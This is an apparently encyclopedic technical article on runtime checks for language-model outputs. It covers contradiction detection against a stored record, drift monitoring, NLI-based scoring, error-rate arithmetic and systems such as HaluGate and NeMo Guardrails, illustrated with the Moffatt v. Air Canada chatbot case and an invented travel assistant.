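# Contradiction Detection and Drift Monitoring as Runtime Checks on Language-Model Outputs

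## Runtime checks, records and the terms used to score them

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Likely text can be false or break the operator's rules. A runtime check tests outputs while the system is in use, whereas other tests examine the model before release. Contradiction detection is a runtime check that compares an output with a record, the stored facts and earlier validated outputs that the operator treats as correct. Drift monitoring compares outputs over weeks or months with a constraint profile, which lists the written rules they should follow and the measurable traits they should have.

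In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a chatbot answer that contradicted a record, in this case a page on the airline's own website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", but it linked to a page that ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full fare and applied for the reduction. Air Canada did not grant it, although an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers disagreed, holding that a company is responsible for everything on its website,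 whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about language models specifically. But the chatbot's wrong answer linked to a page that stated the correct rule, so a program could have checked the answer against that page before the reply was sent.

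An invented travel company runs its assistant on a language model. The assistant's record contains the entries "refund requests must be made before travel" and "order 4417 was sent on 3 March". Its constraint profile has three rules: never promise a refund, always cite the policy, and keep a neutral tone. A customer asks about a refund and her order, and the model produces this draft: "Great news! You can ask for your refund once you are home, and order 4417 went out on 3 March."

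### From output to verdict

The check first breaks the draft into claims, each a single checkable statement. This draft contains two claims, that customers may request refunds after travel and that order 4417 went out on 3 March. "Great news!" contains no claim.

Most published systems use a language model to extract claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes an extractor called Claimify that works sentence by sentence. It removes content that can't be verified, checks for ambiguous wording, and only then splits the sentence into claims. If neither the user's question nor the surrounding text resolves an ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids testing claims the output never made, but a false statement in a discarded sentence goes out unchecked unless the operator treats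 the discard as a warning.

Removing context from a claim can reverse the verdict on it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find evidence that Smith opposed regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false, although that evidence does not contradict the original sentence. The reverse error can occur with the travel assistant. If the extractor drops "once you are home", the remaining claim is that the customer can ask for a refund. That claim agrees with the policy, so the contradiction is lost before the checker compares the two.

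In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) instruct the extractor in their system, HallDetect, to copy claims word for word, because a model that paraphrases may silently correct the error the check is meant to catch. The drawback is that a copied "it" or "they" still refers to something outside the claim.

The program next retrieves the entries that bear on each claim, because a real company's record is too long to compare with every claim in full. Sparse search ranks entries by the words they share with the claim. Dense search compares embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts are similar in meaning, so it can connect "money back" with an entry that mentions only refunds. Hybrid search merges the two rankings. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026)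 uses hybrid search to collect up to 40 candidate passages and passes at most eight of them to the model that judges the claim. The paper illustrates the difficulty of retrieval with the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it requires three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The passage about Alder shares only one content word with the claim, "France".

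This step matters more as the record grows. When Pavlíček and colleagues searched small stores built from the benchmarks' own evidence, a single hybrid search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. When they ran the same claims against the full sources, some twenty million Wikipedia passages and large archives of web pages, the accuracy of the verdicts fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. A two-page refund policy is small enough to search easily, but the search gets harder if a company keeps adding every validated answer to its record.

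The checker then compares each claim with the retrieved text. HallDetect uses a compact classifier trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It splits the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 pieces, at most 31 in all, and compares the claim with each one. The claim's score is the highest probability of entailment for any piece minus the highest probability of contradiction for any piece. With invented figures, the claim about order 4417 might score 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95, and the claim about late refunds 0.04 − 0.93 = −0.89.

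To score a whole response, Oukelmoun and colleagues subtract the geometric mean of the claim scores from 1, so a high result means a suspect response. If any claim scores zero or less, the response scores 1. The travel assistant's draft therefore fails, however good its other half is. Claims that the source doesn't address score near zero, and their effect depends on how many other claims the response contains. Two claims at 0.95 and one at 0.02 give a response score of 0.74, above the threshold of 0.5 at which HallDetect flags a response. With nine claims at 0.95 and the same weak claim, the score is 0.35, which passes. A long response can therefore pass with an unsupported claim, but not with one whose contradiction outweighs its support.

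*CLAIMGATE* (2026) is a system for checking spoken legal and clinical claims. A language model receives five retrieved rules and must restate the claim, pick one of the rules or none, quote the deciding words, and mark the claim and rule as same, different or unrelated. Ordinary code, rather than the model, then converts the mark into a verdict of supported, contradicted or not covered.

Such code can also do harm. In one example from Pavlíček and colleagues, retrieval found a sentence refuting the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions of workers. The judging model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but put "supported" in the verdict field of the same reply. A validation rule found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", so the final answer was wrong even though the model had all the evidence.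 Single-pass hybrid search returned 34 claims as lacking evidence when the benchmark had a definite answer for them, and in 33 of these the complete evidence had reached the model. The model abstained on 15 of the 33, and validation rules overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. These counts come from one fairly small model and 293 claims, and the proportions may well differ elsewhere, but ten judging models from eight families also showed both abstentions and overturned verdicts.

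### From verdict to action

An alarm is any output that a check flags, whatever the system does next. The mildest response is to log it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a filter that tests whether a response is grounded in its source. The filter can be set to replace a failing response with a standard message or only to report the detection. *VeriSim* (2026), which simulates patients to test medical AI, regenerates a simulated patient's reply if even one claim in it is found to be fabricated. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) covers AI agents, systems that act by sending commands to other software. Its guardrails examine each command before it runs and can return corrective feedback. Once the agent has used up its retries, the guardrail blocks the command permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history. *ElephantBroker* (2026), also built for agents, can additionally hold an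 action until the agent supplies evidence.

Blocking the travel company's draft would stop the false statement about refunds, but it would also withhold the correct news about order 4417. Rewriting is better in this case because the record contains the sentence that should replace the false one. If the record itself is in doubt, a person has to check it.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a software library for adding runtime controls to a language model. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes "output rails", which inspect the generated response before it reaches the user and can allow, edit or block it. The fact-checking rail is one of these. According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, it puts the retrieved passages and the whole response in a prompt, asks a language model whether the passages entail the response, yes or no, and converts the reply into a score between 0 and 1.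 If the score is below 0.5, the assistant refuses to answer. If the checking model reaches its token limit before giving a verdict, the score is 0 and the response is not sent. The rail runs only where the developer has enabled it, which avoids unnecessary fact checks on small talk.

This pipeline is shorter than the one above. It does not extract claims, so a response that is half right gets a single verdict, and a "no" can mean either that the passages contradict the response or that they don't cover it. In *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), which introduced the library, the rail reached about 80% accuracy with two OpenAI models of the time, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. That figure is now of historical interest, since NVIDIA says the rail's performance depends strongly on how well the chosen model follows the prompt.

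### One output and a series of outputs

The travel assistant's draft contradicts the record once and breaks the constraint profile twice, because it cites no policy and "Great news!" is not neutral in tone. Anyone with the draft, the record and the profile can find all three problems without seeing another reply.

Drift is a lasting movement of outputs away from the constraint profile or a measured baseline, so a single reply cannot establish it. For example, if 2 in 100 replies were effusive in March and 9 in 100 were in June, the rate has changed, but any one of the effusive June replies could have appeared in March. Even a glaring contradiction does not show drift by itself, because the assistant may have been making the same mistake at the same rate since deployment.

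### Scoring a check

A check can flag a sound output or miss a faulty one, and the measures of its quality all come from counting these two errors and the two kinds of correct result. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges, which are classifiers (here typically language models) that score another system's outputs. Each judge rated 1,000 outputs, of which 83 were faulty.

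| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 63 | 47 |
| Faulty outputs missed | 20 | 36 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 133 | 69 |
| Sound outputs passed | 784 | 848 |
| Detection rate | 76% | 57% |
| False-alarm rate | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Precision | 32% | 41% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The detection rate, also called recall, sensitivity or true-positive rate, is the share of faulty items that raise an alarm. For Judge A, it is 63 of 83. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that raise an alarm, which is 133 of 917 for the same judge. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 63 of 196. It depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are faulty, so a judge's precision varies with the traffic it checks.

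Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 84.7% for Judge A and 89.5% for Judge B. A program that never raised an alarm would score higher than both, because 91.7% of the outputs were sound. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the detection rate with the share of sound outputs that pass. Judge A scores (0.76 + 0.855) / 2 = 0.81, and the program that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

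Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by balanced accuracy. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, this method picked the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy. The best judge was the one that best ranked several models by how often they misbehave. An operator who blocks every flagged reply, however, might reasonably prefer Judge B, which stops about half as many sound replies. Collot and colleagues also warn that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may still have lower precision or more false alarms.

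Many checkers return a score, and the operator must choose a decision threshold above which a score raises an alarm. For example, three faulty replies might have suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four sound replies scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the faulty replies and flags no sound ones. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three but also flags one sound reply. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here J is 0.75 at the lower threshold and 0.67 at the higher one, so the lower threshold is better by this measure. They add that the labelled examples used to choose the threshold should be separate from those used to grade the judge.

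The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. In the example, the faulty reply scores higher in eleven of the twelve such pairs, so the area is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A checker with a large area can still perform badly in a running system, because the system uses a single threshold, which may be poorly chosen.

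The same error rates also affect how much change a judge measures over time. If a share x of outputs is truly faulty, a judge with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f will on average flag a share y = d·x + f·(1 − x). Suppose a judge with Judge A's error rates monitors the travel assistant's tone. In March, with 2% of replies effusive, it flags 15.7% of them, and in June, with 9%, it flags 20.0%. The true rise is seven points, but the measured rise is a little over four, because every true difference is multiplied by J, here 0.61. Collot and colleagues derive this for comparisons between models and assume that the judge's error rates are the same for each. Applying it over time assumes that the judge is as strict in June as it was in March. If the judge had become stricter, the flagged share could rise by the same amount with no change in the assistant.

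## Contradiction, lack of support and falsehood

Counting a checker's errors requires agreement on which claims are faulty. Most contradiction checks use the criteria of natural language inference (NLI), the task that HallDetect's classifier performs. NLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis. In a runtime check, the premise is an entry in the record and the hypothesis is a claim from the output. The pair is an entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, a contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither.

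*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gave these labels their working definitions. About 2,500 online workers read captions of photographs without seeing the photographs. For each caption, they were asked to write a new one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave animals outdoors as a true caption, puppies chasing a stick as a possible one and pets sitting on a couch as a false one. Four more people then labelled about 57,000 of the 570,152 caption pairs. All five labels, including the original writer's, matched for 58% of these pairs, and at least three matched for 98%. People agreed most about contradictions and least about neutral pairs.

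"Definitely false" still leaves room for interpretation. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) contrasts a strict logical standard, under which two sentences contradict each other only if no possible world makes both true, with a looser one, under which they only have to be extremely unlikely to be true together. The paper adopts the looser standard because it matches human intuition, and so counts "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as a contradiction, although each could have sold the other a boat. For a check that may block a reply, the better starting point is the strict standard, which requires that the claim and the record cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. The looser standard could block true replies about unusual events, such as an order leaving the warehouse in two parcels, which a company with thousands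 of orders will see regularly.

### What a checker can and cannot determine

Comparing a claim with the record shows whether the record supports or contradicts it, but not whether the claim is false, because the record may be wrong. Suppose the travel company's record gives 3 March as the dispatch date of order 4417. The parcel may have left that day, or it may have left on 5 March and a clerk mistyped the date.

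| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The record entails it | "It went out on 3 March", and it did | "It went out on 3 March", but the clerk mistyped the date |
| The record is silent | "It weighs two kilograms", and it does | "It weighs two kilograms", but it weighs three |
| The record contradicts it | "It went out on 5 March", and the clerk mistyped the date | "It went out on 5 March", but it left on 3 March |

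A checker can determine only the row. If the clerk recorded the wrong date and the assistant repeats it, the output agrees with the record and the checker raises no alarm. If the assistant has the right date from another source, such as a courier's message that the customer pasted into the chat, the checker flags a true answer. That alarm correctly reports that the answer contradicts the record, but it would be wrong to take it to mean that the answer is false.

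A contradicted claim is also unsupported, but most unsupported claims contradict nothing in the record. A yes-or-no verdict, like that of the NeMo fact-checking rail, doesn't distinguish the two cases, though they call for different responses. When the record doesn't address a claim, it contains nothing to replace the claim with, so the assistant can only drop the claim, mark it as uncertain or pass it to a person.

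The choice of premise matters as much as the labels. Protect AI's *Factual Consistency Scanner* applies an NLI model to the user's prompt and the generated output, and flags the output if the score crosses a threshold. If a customer writes that refunds are available after travel and the assistant correctly replies that they aren't, such a scanner may flag the correction because it uses the customer's mistaken claim as the premise.

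Wrong records can last a long time. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, used an NLI model to compare the introductions of Wikipedia articles in different languages, after machine translation into English. Of the 53 sentences in the introductions on *Dracula*, the model ranked one from the French page as most likely to conflict with the others. It gave a different nationality for the novel's author, Bram Stoker. An editor had added it in January 2017, and it stayed up for more than five years. Schuster and colleagues do not say which version was right. If the French page was wrong, an assistant that used that page as its record would have passed the wrong nationality and flagged the right one throughout that time.

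A record that includes earlier validated outputs adds a further risk. If a wrong answer passes validation once, it becomes an entry that supports the same answer when it appears again and contradicts any correction.

### Pairs that test the definition

Suppose the record contains "order 4417 was sent on 3 March", and the assistant writes that order 4417 went out on 5 March. These statements contradict each other if there was one parcel, but both can be true if the warehouse split the order. The sentences alone don't show which happened, and NLI datasets rely on an assumption about this. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. If annotators never assumed a shared event, they would find contradictions only between broad universal statements,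 but if they always assumed one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court would contradict a sentence about someone having a sandwich for lunch. Bowman and colleagues chose photo captions because both sentences then describe a single scene.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced *MultiNLI*, a dataset that covers more abstract writing, including government documents. Its annotators still agreed well on the labels, which shows that people can apply one reading of the task consistently. But their agreement doesn't make that reading safe for a search through a company's record, because the search returns sentences about other parcels, customers and years.

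Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, measured what happens when the assumption fails. They retrieved Wikipedia sentences for claims from two fact-checking datasets and kept pairs in which the sentence came from the wrong page but an NLI model had predicted entailment or contradiction. In one pair, the claim was that Wales has a large region rich in coal, the sentence concerned rare-earth deposits in an unnamed place, and the model predicted a contradiction. Chen and colleagues labelled 1,143 such pairs by hand and found that 905 were neutral, 135 had an ambiguous reference, 37 were entailments and only 66 were contradictions. A model they trained on five NLI datasets detected 61 of the 66, but only 15.8% of its contradiction predictions were right, which implies more than 300 wrong ones. An operator should expect higher precision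 in ordinary use, because the selection favoured pairs that a similar model had already got wrong. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose language model since superseded, reached a precision of 36.8% on the same pairs but detected only 59.1% of the contradictions.

Knowing which relations allow only one value helps a checker detect contradictions. Mozart had one birthplace, so "Mozart was born in Salzburg" contradicts "Mozart was born in Vienna", but he could visit both cities. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, built a program that learned such single-valued relations from statements on 117 million web pages, then collected cases in which one name had two values. They checked 8,844 of these apparent contradictions by hand and found that 110 (1.2%) were genuine. Many of the others arose because two people shared a name, such as John Smith, because one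 place was inside the other, as Salzburg is in Austria, or because the two values were synonyms, such as renal failure and kidney failure. For the travel company, each parcel has one dispatch date, but an order can have several. If the record stores dates under parcel numbers and the extractor keeps the number in the claim, the checker can compare dates for the same parcel.

A general rule and its exception cause a different difficulty. Suppose the record contains the rule "refund requests must be made before travel" and another entry that allows customers whose flight the airline cancelled to apply afterwards. The assistant tells such a customer that she can still apply. This answer follows from the exception but contradicts the rule read alone. The two entries also contradict each other if taken literally, but people understand that the exception overrides the rule. A checker that processes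 one sentence at a time can't apply the exception to the rule. The simplest remedy is to write both in the same entry, so that a search never returns one without the other. If the record contains no exception, the answer does contradict it, even if staff grant such requests every day.

"Over 100 staff" and "about 250" are compatible, since 250 is over 100. The program that de Marneffe and colleagues built converts numbers into ranges, so it doesn't treat "over 100" and 200 as a mismatch. Entailment depends on which statement is the record and which is the claim, while contradiction doesn't. A record with "about 250" entails the claim "over 100". A record with "over 100" leaves the claim "about 250" unsupported, because a staff of 130 would also fit the record. A check for contradiction alone would pass the claim in both cases.

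Ranges don't resolve every numerical case. De Marneffe and colleagues label a report of more than 50 civilians killed in Qana as contradicting another of 28 confirmed dead so far. Under the strict standard the two are compatible, because confirmed deaths can lag behind actual ones. Their program also wrongly flagged a mismatch between a 32% rise in Nike's profit and a 12% rise in its US orders. Such cases matter because numerical conflicts were the largest group, at 29%, of the 131 contradictions they collected from news, Wikipedia and other real texts.

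Hedging changes what a claim asserts. The record gives 3 March, and the assistant writes that the order may have gone out on 5 March. If "may" means only that the speaker doesn't know, the sentence can be true whatever the date was. If it means that the company's records leave 5 March open, the entry refutes it. Either way, the answer is poor because the record gives the date. "May" can also grant permission, which makes the conflict with "may not" plain. De Marneffe and colleagues give the example of one statement that a court may allow the winning party its legal fees and another that the party may not recover them.

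Attribution raises the same problem. In one example that De Marneffe and colleagues mark as a contradiction, eyewitnesses said that a man jumped over the turnstile at Stockwell station, while leaked documents suggested that he walked in casually. The two sentences are consistent under the strict standard, because both sources could have given those accounts. But a customer who reads "a colleague told me that refunds are possible after travel" will act on the part about refunds. A reasonable design tests the hedged or attributed claim against the record and treats the hedge or attribution as a reason for a milder response.

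In the last case, the claim conflicts with two entries together but with neither alone. The record contains the entries that everyone in team B works remotely and that Ana is in team B, and the assistant writes that Ana works in the office. The claim is compatible with the first entry, because Ana might be in another team, and with the second, because team B might work in the office. Even a perfect NLI model should therefore return "neutral" when it compares the claim with each entry separately. Ritter and colleagues describe this as a case where a text T and a hypothesis H are consistent by themselves, but T together with background knowledge K implies that H is false, written (K ∧ T) ⊨ ¬H. Here T is Ana's membership in team B, H is the claim, and K is the rule about team B plus the unstated assumption that a remote worker does not also work in the office.

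*LongHarness Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on conflicts of this kind. Each test contains 700 memos with 2,500 statements about people, organisations and objects. Exactly 15 memos conflict with the rest, but no conflict is visible in a single memo. For example, one memo states that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another lists her time as Monday at 9 a.m., and a third lists the time of the course's teacher as Friday at 2 p.m. An efficient agent reads everything once, builds a table or graph of the relationships and combines facts from it. An agent that searches separately for evidence on each suspicious memo can reread the same text many times and still miss the conflict. Checking every combination would also take many tests, because a record of 500 sentences contains 124,750 pairs to test against each claim, and some conflicts involve three or more entries.

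### Comparing a claim with every entry

The usual algorithm sets joint conflicts aside. It splits the record into sentences, runs an NLI model on the claim paired with each one, and keeps the highest contradiction score:

C(h) = max of c(r₁, h), c(r₂, h), …, c(rₙ, h)

Here h is the claim, r₁ to rₙ are the record sentences, and c is the model's contradiction score for one pair. If C(h) exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm. In an example with invented scores, the claim that a customer can request a refund once she is home might score 0.93 against the refund rule, 0.02 against the entry on order 4417 and 0.05 against a baggage rule. C(h) is then 0.93, and the program can show the operator which sentence produced that score.

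*SummaC* (2021), which compares summaries with their sources, starts from a matrix of NLI scores, one for each pair of source and summary sentences. Schuster and colleagues keep the highest entailment and contradiction scores. Their program returns the label with the higher score if that score exceeds 0.5, and neutral otherwise. Working sentence by sentence suits NLI models, which mostly train on short texts, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the length of the record. For short claims about documents too long for their model to read at once, their method raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, from 0.21 to 0.41. They acknowledge that it does not directly support inferences from several sentences.

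Keeping only the maximum score also mishandles a rule with an exception. If the general refund rule scores 0.94 for contradiction and the exception scores 0.91 for entailment, the verdict is contradiction, even though the 0.03 difference is meaningless. Schuster and colleagues tested a remedy that joins the highest-scoring sentences for both labels into one premise and reruns the model on it. They used a model that had not been trained on contracts and tested it on contracts averaging 80 sentences. Joining the top five sentences for each label raised F1 for contradictions from 0.26 to 0.40.

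A larger weakness of taking the maximum is that false alarms become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose the model wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless pairs as contradictions, and these errors are independent. A sound claim then avoids an alarm only if every comparison is correct. With 500 sentences, the probability is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so about 39% of sound claims raise an alarm. A reply with five sound claims would avoid an alarm only about 8% of the time.

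| Sentences compared | 0.01% error per pair | 0.1% error per pair | 1% error per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% | nearly 100% |

To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% with 500 sentences, the model could err on only about one harmless pair in 50,000. Because the false-alarm rate rises as the record grows, a checker that performs well in its first month may flag most sound claims a year later, even if the model has not changed.

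Real errors are not independent. An ambiguous claim may be wrongly flagged as contradicting twenty entries, and a clear one none. For the 500-sentence record, an average error rate of 0.1% per pair means that the share of sound claims that raise an alarm could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the errors fall on the same few claims, to 50%, if no claim attracts more than one. The 39% figure assumes independence and is near the upper end of this range, so it indicates the risk but doesn't predict the actual share.

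The assumed error of 0.1% per pair may be too low. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging what several AI agents have stored, uses an NLI model to stop contradictory entries from merging. In a sample of 48 pairs, the model caught all eight contradictions but also wrongly flagged 13 of the other 40 pairs, for a precision of 0.381. The sample is small, and wrongly refusing to merge two entries is a safe error for MELD, but that rate would be too high for an algorithm that takes the maximum over hundreds of entries. Unrelated entries can also cause false flags. When Chen and colleagues compared claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages about other subjects, their NLI model predicted contradiction much more often than entailment.

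Retrieving a few sentences first gives the checker fewer chances to err. With eight sentences and the same 0.1% error rate per sentence, only 0.8% of sound claims raise an alarm. But the conflicting sentence may not be among the eight. If retrieval finds it for 90% of contradictions and the checker recognises 90% of those, the detection rate is 81%. Nothing in the result shows when retrieval has missed the sentence.

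Similarity is also an imperfect way to find contradictions, since a sentence can closely resemble a claim and still be neutral toward it. On the same contracts, Schuster and colleagues measured what share of the returned sentences were relevant once a method had found 80% of the relevant ones. The share was about 6% when ranking by shared words, 31% with sentence embeddings, and 41% with the NLI model's own scores. However, the NLI ranking requires comparing the claim with every sentence, which loses the computational saving that retrieval was meant to provide.

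*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a system that stores an agent's memories as a graph and checks new entries against related ones. When the researchers inserted 50 errors into guidelines on high blood pressure, MOSAIC caught 64% to 69% of them, depending on the type of error, while six other memory systems caught 2% to 14%. About 60% of MOSAIC's misses were logical contradictions between entries too far apart in the graph for its nearest-neighbour search to find. The other 40% or so were wrong numbers within a plausible range, which the language model used to judge conflicts could not clearly identify as conflicts.

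An operator who checks the record against itself faces the same choice on a larger scale. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) lists how many comparisons or model calls several methods need. Comparing every pair among 500 entries takes 124,750 comparisons, and at the error rate assumed above, a perfectly consistent record would produce about 125 false contradictions. Comparing each entry only with its eight nearest neighbours takes 4,000 comparisons. Asking a model whether the whole set is jointly consistent takes one call and could in principle catch a case like Ana's, but an answer of "no" would not identify the entries at fault.

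### HaluGate: finding the error, then labelling it

vLLM is open-source software for running language models on servers. In December 2025 its Semantic Router team introduced HaluGate, which checks an answer against data that the model has just received from a tool such as a database lookup. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* gives the example of a user who asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers 1950 and 500 metres. The tool's result serves as the record, so HaluGate does not have to search for the relevant entry.

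A small classifier first decides whether the question calls for facts. Requests for poems or help with code skip the remaining steps. For a factual question with a tool result, a detector reads the result, the question and the answer together and labels each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer as supported or unsupported. HaluGate keeps labels above a confidence threshold, 0.8 by default, and merges neighbouring flagged tokens into spans, in this example "1950" and "500 meters". An NLI model then compares each span with the tool result.

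| NLI label | Meaning for the flagged span | Severity | What HaluGate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Conflicts with the tool result | 4 | Flags an error |
| Neutral | Has no support in the tool result | 2 | Flags it as unverifiable |
| Entailment | Has support after all | 0 | Drops the flag |

The operator can have HaluGate add a warning to a flagged answer's technical header, show a warning in the text, only log the answer, or replace it with an error message. If the question calls for facts but no tool result exists, HaluGate can mark the answer as unverified. The operator can therefore distinguish answers that the record contradicts, answers that it neither supports nor contradicts, and answers that have no record to check against.

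The developers separated detection from labelling after trying to do both at once. Token detection alone reached an F1 of 59% on unsupported text. It missed nearly half of that text, and about a third of its flags were wrong. A single model with five classes, including supported, contradiction and fabrication, reached only 21.7%. They concluded that classifying tokens cannot establish why something is wrong. A plausible reason is that the label depends on how a whole statement relates to the source. The token "1950" is a contradiction if the tool result gives another year and a fabrication if it gives none. NLI models train on pairs of statements, and in the developers' example the NLI model receives "built in 1950" rather than just the year.

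However, the gap between 59% and 21.7% overstates the case for two stages. A five-class model's score drops whenever it confuses a contradiction with a fabrication, even if it was right to flag the text, and a two-class detector can't make that mistake. The failure of one five-class model also doesn't rule out a better one. vLLM gives no F1 for the two stages together, but its figures imply an upper limit of about 69%. The NLI model checks only text the detector has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover missed errors. If it removed every false alarm and kept every correct flag, precision would be 100% and the detection rate would stay at about 53%.

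The design does keep errors from accumulating across record sentences, because the number of NLI comparisons depends on the number of flagged spans. It is also fast, with a reported delay of 76 milliseconds in typical cases and 162 in slow ones, according to the developers, compared with 5 to 30 seconds for generating an answer. However, detection takes longer as the source grows, at about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000, so the method suits a short tool result better than a company's whole record. HaluGate also treats whatever the tool returns as true. If the database had the wrong construction date for the tower and the model copied it, the detector should mark the date as supported, and the date would never reach the NLI model.

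## How accurately checkers compare an output with its source

HaluGate's scores describe a single program. Comparing checkers requires a shared set of claims, each with a source text and a human label. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a public benchmark of this kind, LLM-AggreFact. Its sources include news articles, interviews, web pages and Wikipedia paragraphs. Language models wrote most of the claims, and nobody inserted artificial errors, so the errors are ones that models really make. People labeled each claim "supported" or "unsupported".

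The items can be subtle. In one interview, a speaker predicts that airlines will blame weather and labour problems and call both beyond their control. Another speaker disagrees about labour but says "Weather, I understand." The claim to check is that some airlines make this argument about both factors, "but experts disagree". It is unsupported because the second speaker accepts the point about weather, though the rest of the claim is correct.

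The test set contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) counts 22,832 as supported and 6,488 as unsupported. RAGTruth, which tests answers written from retrieved documents, supplies 16,371 claims, while WiCE, which pairs Wikipedia sentences with the pages they cite, supplies only 358. The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the results equally, so a claim in a small dataset can affect the overall score far more than a claim in a large one. One wrong verdict on the 57 unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, lowers the overall score by 0.08 points. Lowering it by the same amount takes about 265 wrong verdicts on supported RAGTruth claims.

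### From MiniCheck to the November 2026 leaderboard

The MiniCheck models are now mainly of historical interest, but later checkers also train on synthetic claims. Labelling real errors is slow, so the developers had GPT-3.5 split human-written claims into single facts and GPT-4 write a pair of sentences that support each fact only when combined. For example, "everyone in team B works remotely" and "Ana is in team B" together support the fact that Ana works remotely. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and another that left one out, so the second looked much like the first but no longer supported the claim. Another method started from real documents and removed one sentence at a time.

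The developers combined 14,000 such examples with 21,000 from an existing inference dataset. Their best model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7 on the ten datasets then in the benchmark, and GPT-4 scored 75.3. Checking the whole test set cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting the claims into single facts before checking them raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered the small model's by 1.4. It also required two to four times as many checks. An operator may still want to split claims, because doing so shows which part of a partly correct reply is wrong.

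In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to justify its verdicts. They generated 86,024 claims from web documents. Half were supported by the document, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter added information it did not contain. A large and a small model each wrote a verdict with reasons for every claim, and HalluGuard was trained to prefer the large model's answer. HalluGuard averaged 75.7 on LLM-AggreFact, against 73.8 for the model it was built from and 77.4 for a later MiniCheck model with seven billion parameters. When Bergeron and colleagues switched off HalluGuard's intermediate reasoning, its average fell to 67.6.

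On RAGTruth, HalluGuard caught 984 of 1,266 unsupported claims (77.7%). It also wrongly flagged 1,396 of 15,045 supported claims. That rate is only 9.3%, but unsupported claims are rare in this dataset, so false alarms outnumbered correct flags.

By November 2026, the top five published systems on the leaderboard were all decision models, which return one of a fixed set of answers with a probability and write no text. The table compares the balanced accuracy of these five systems, GauntletScore and the two older checkers on four of the datasets.

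| System | Average of 11 | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA | REVEAL | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 87.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
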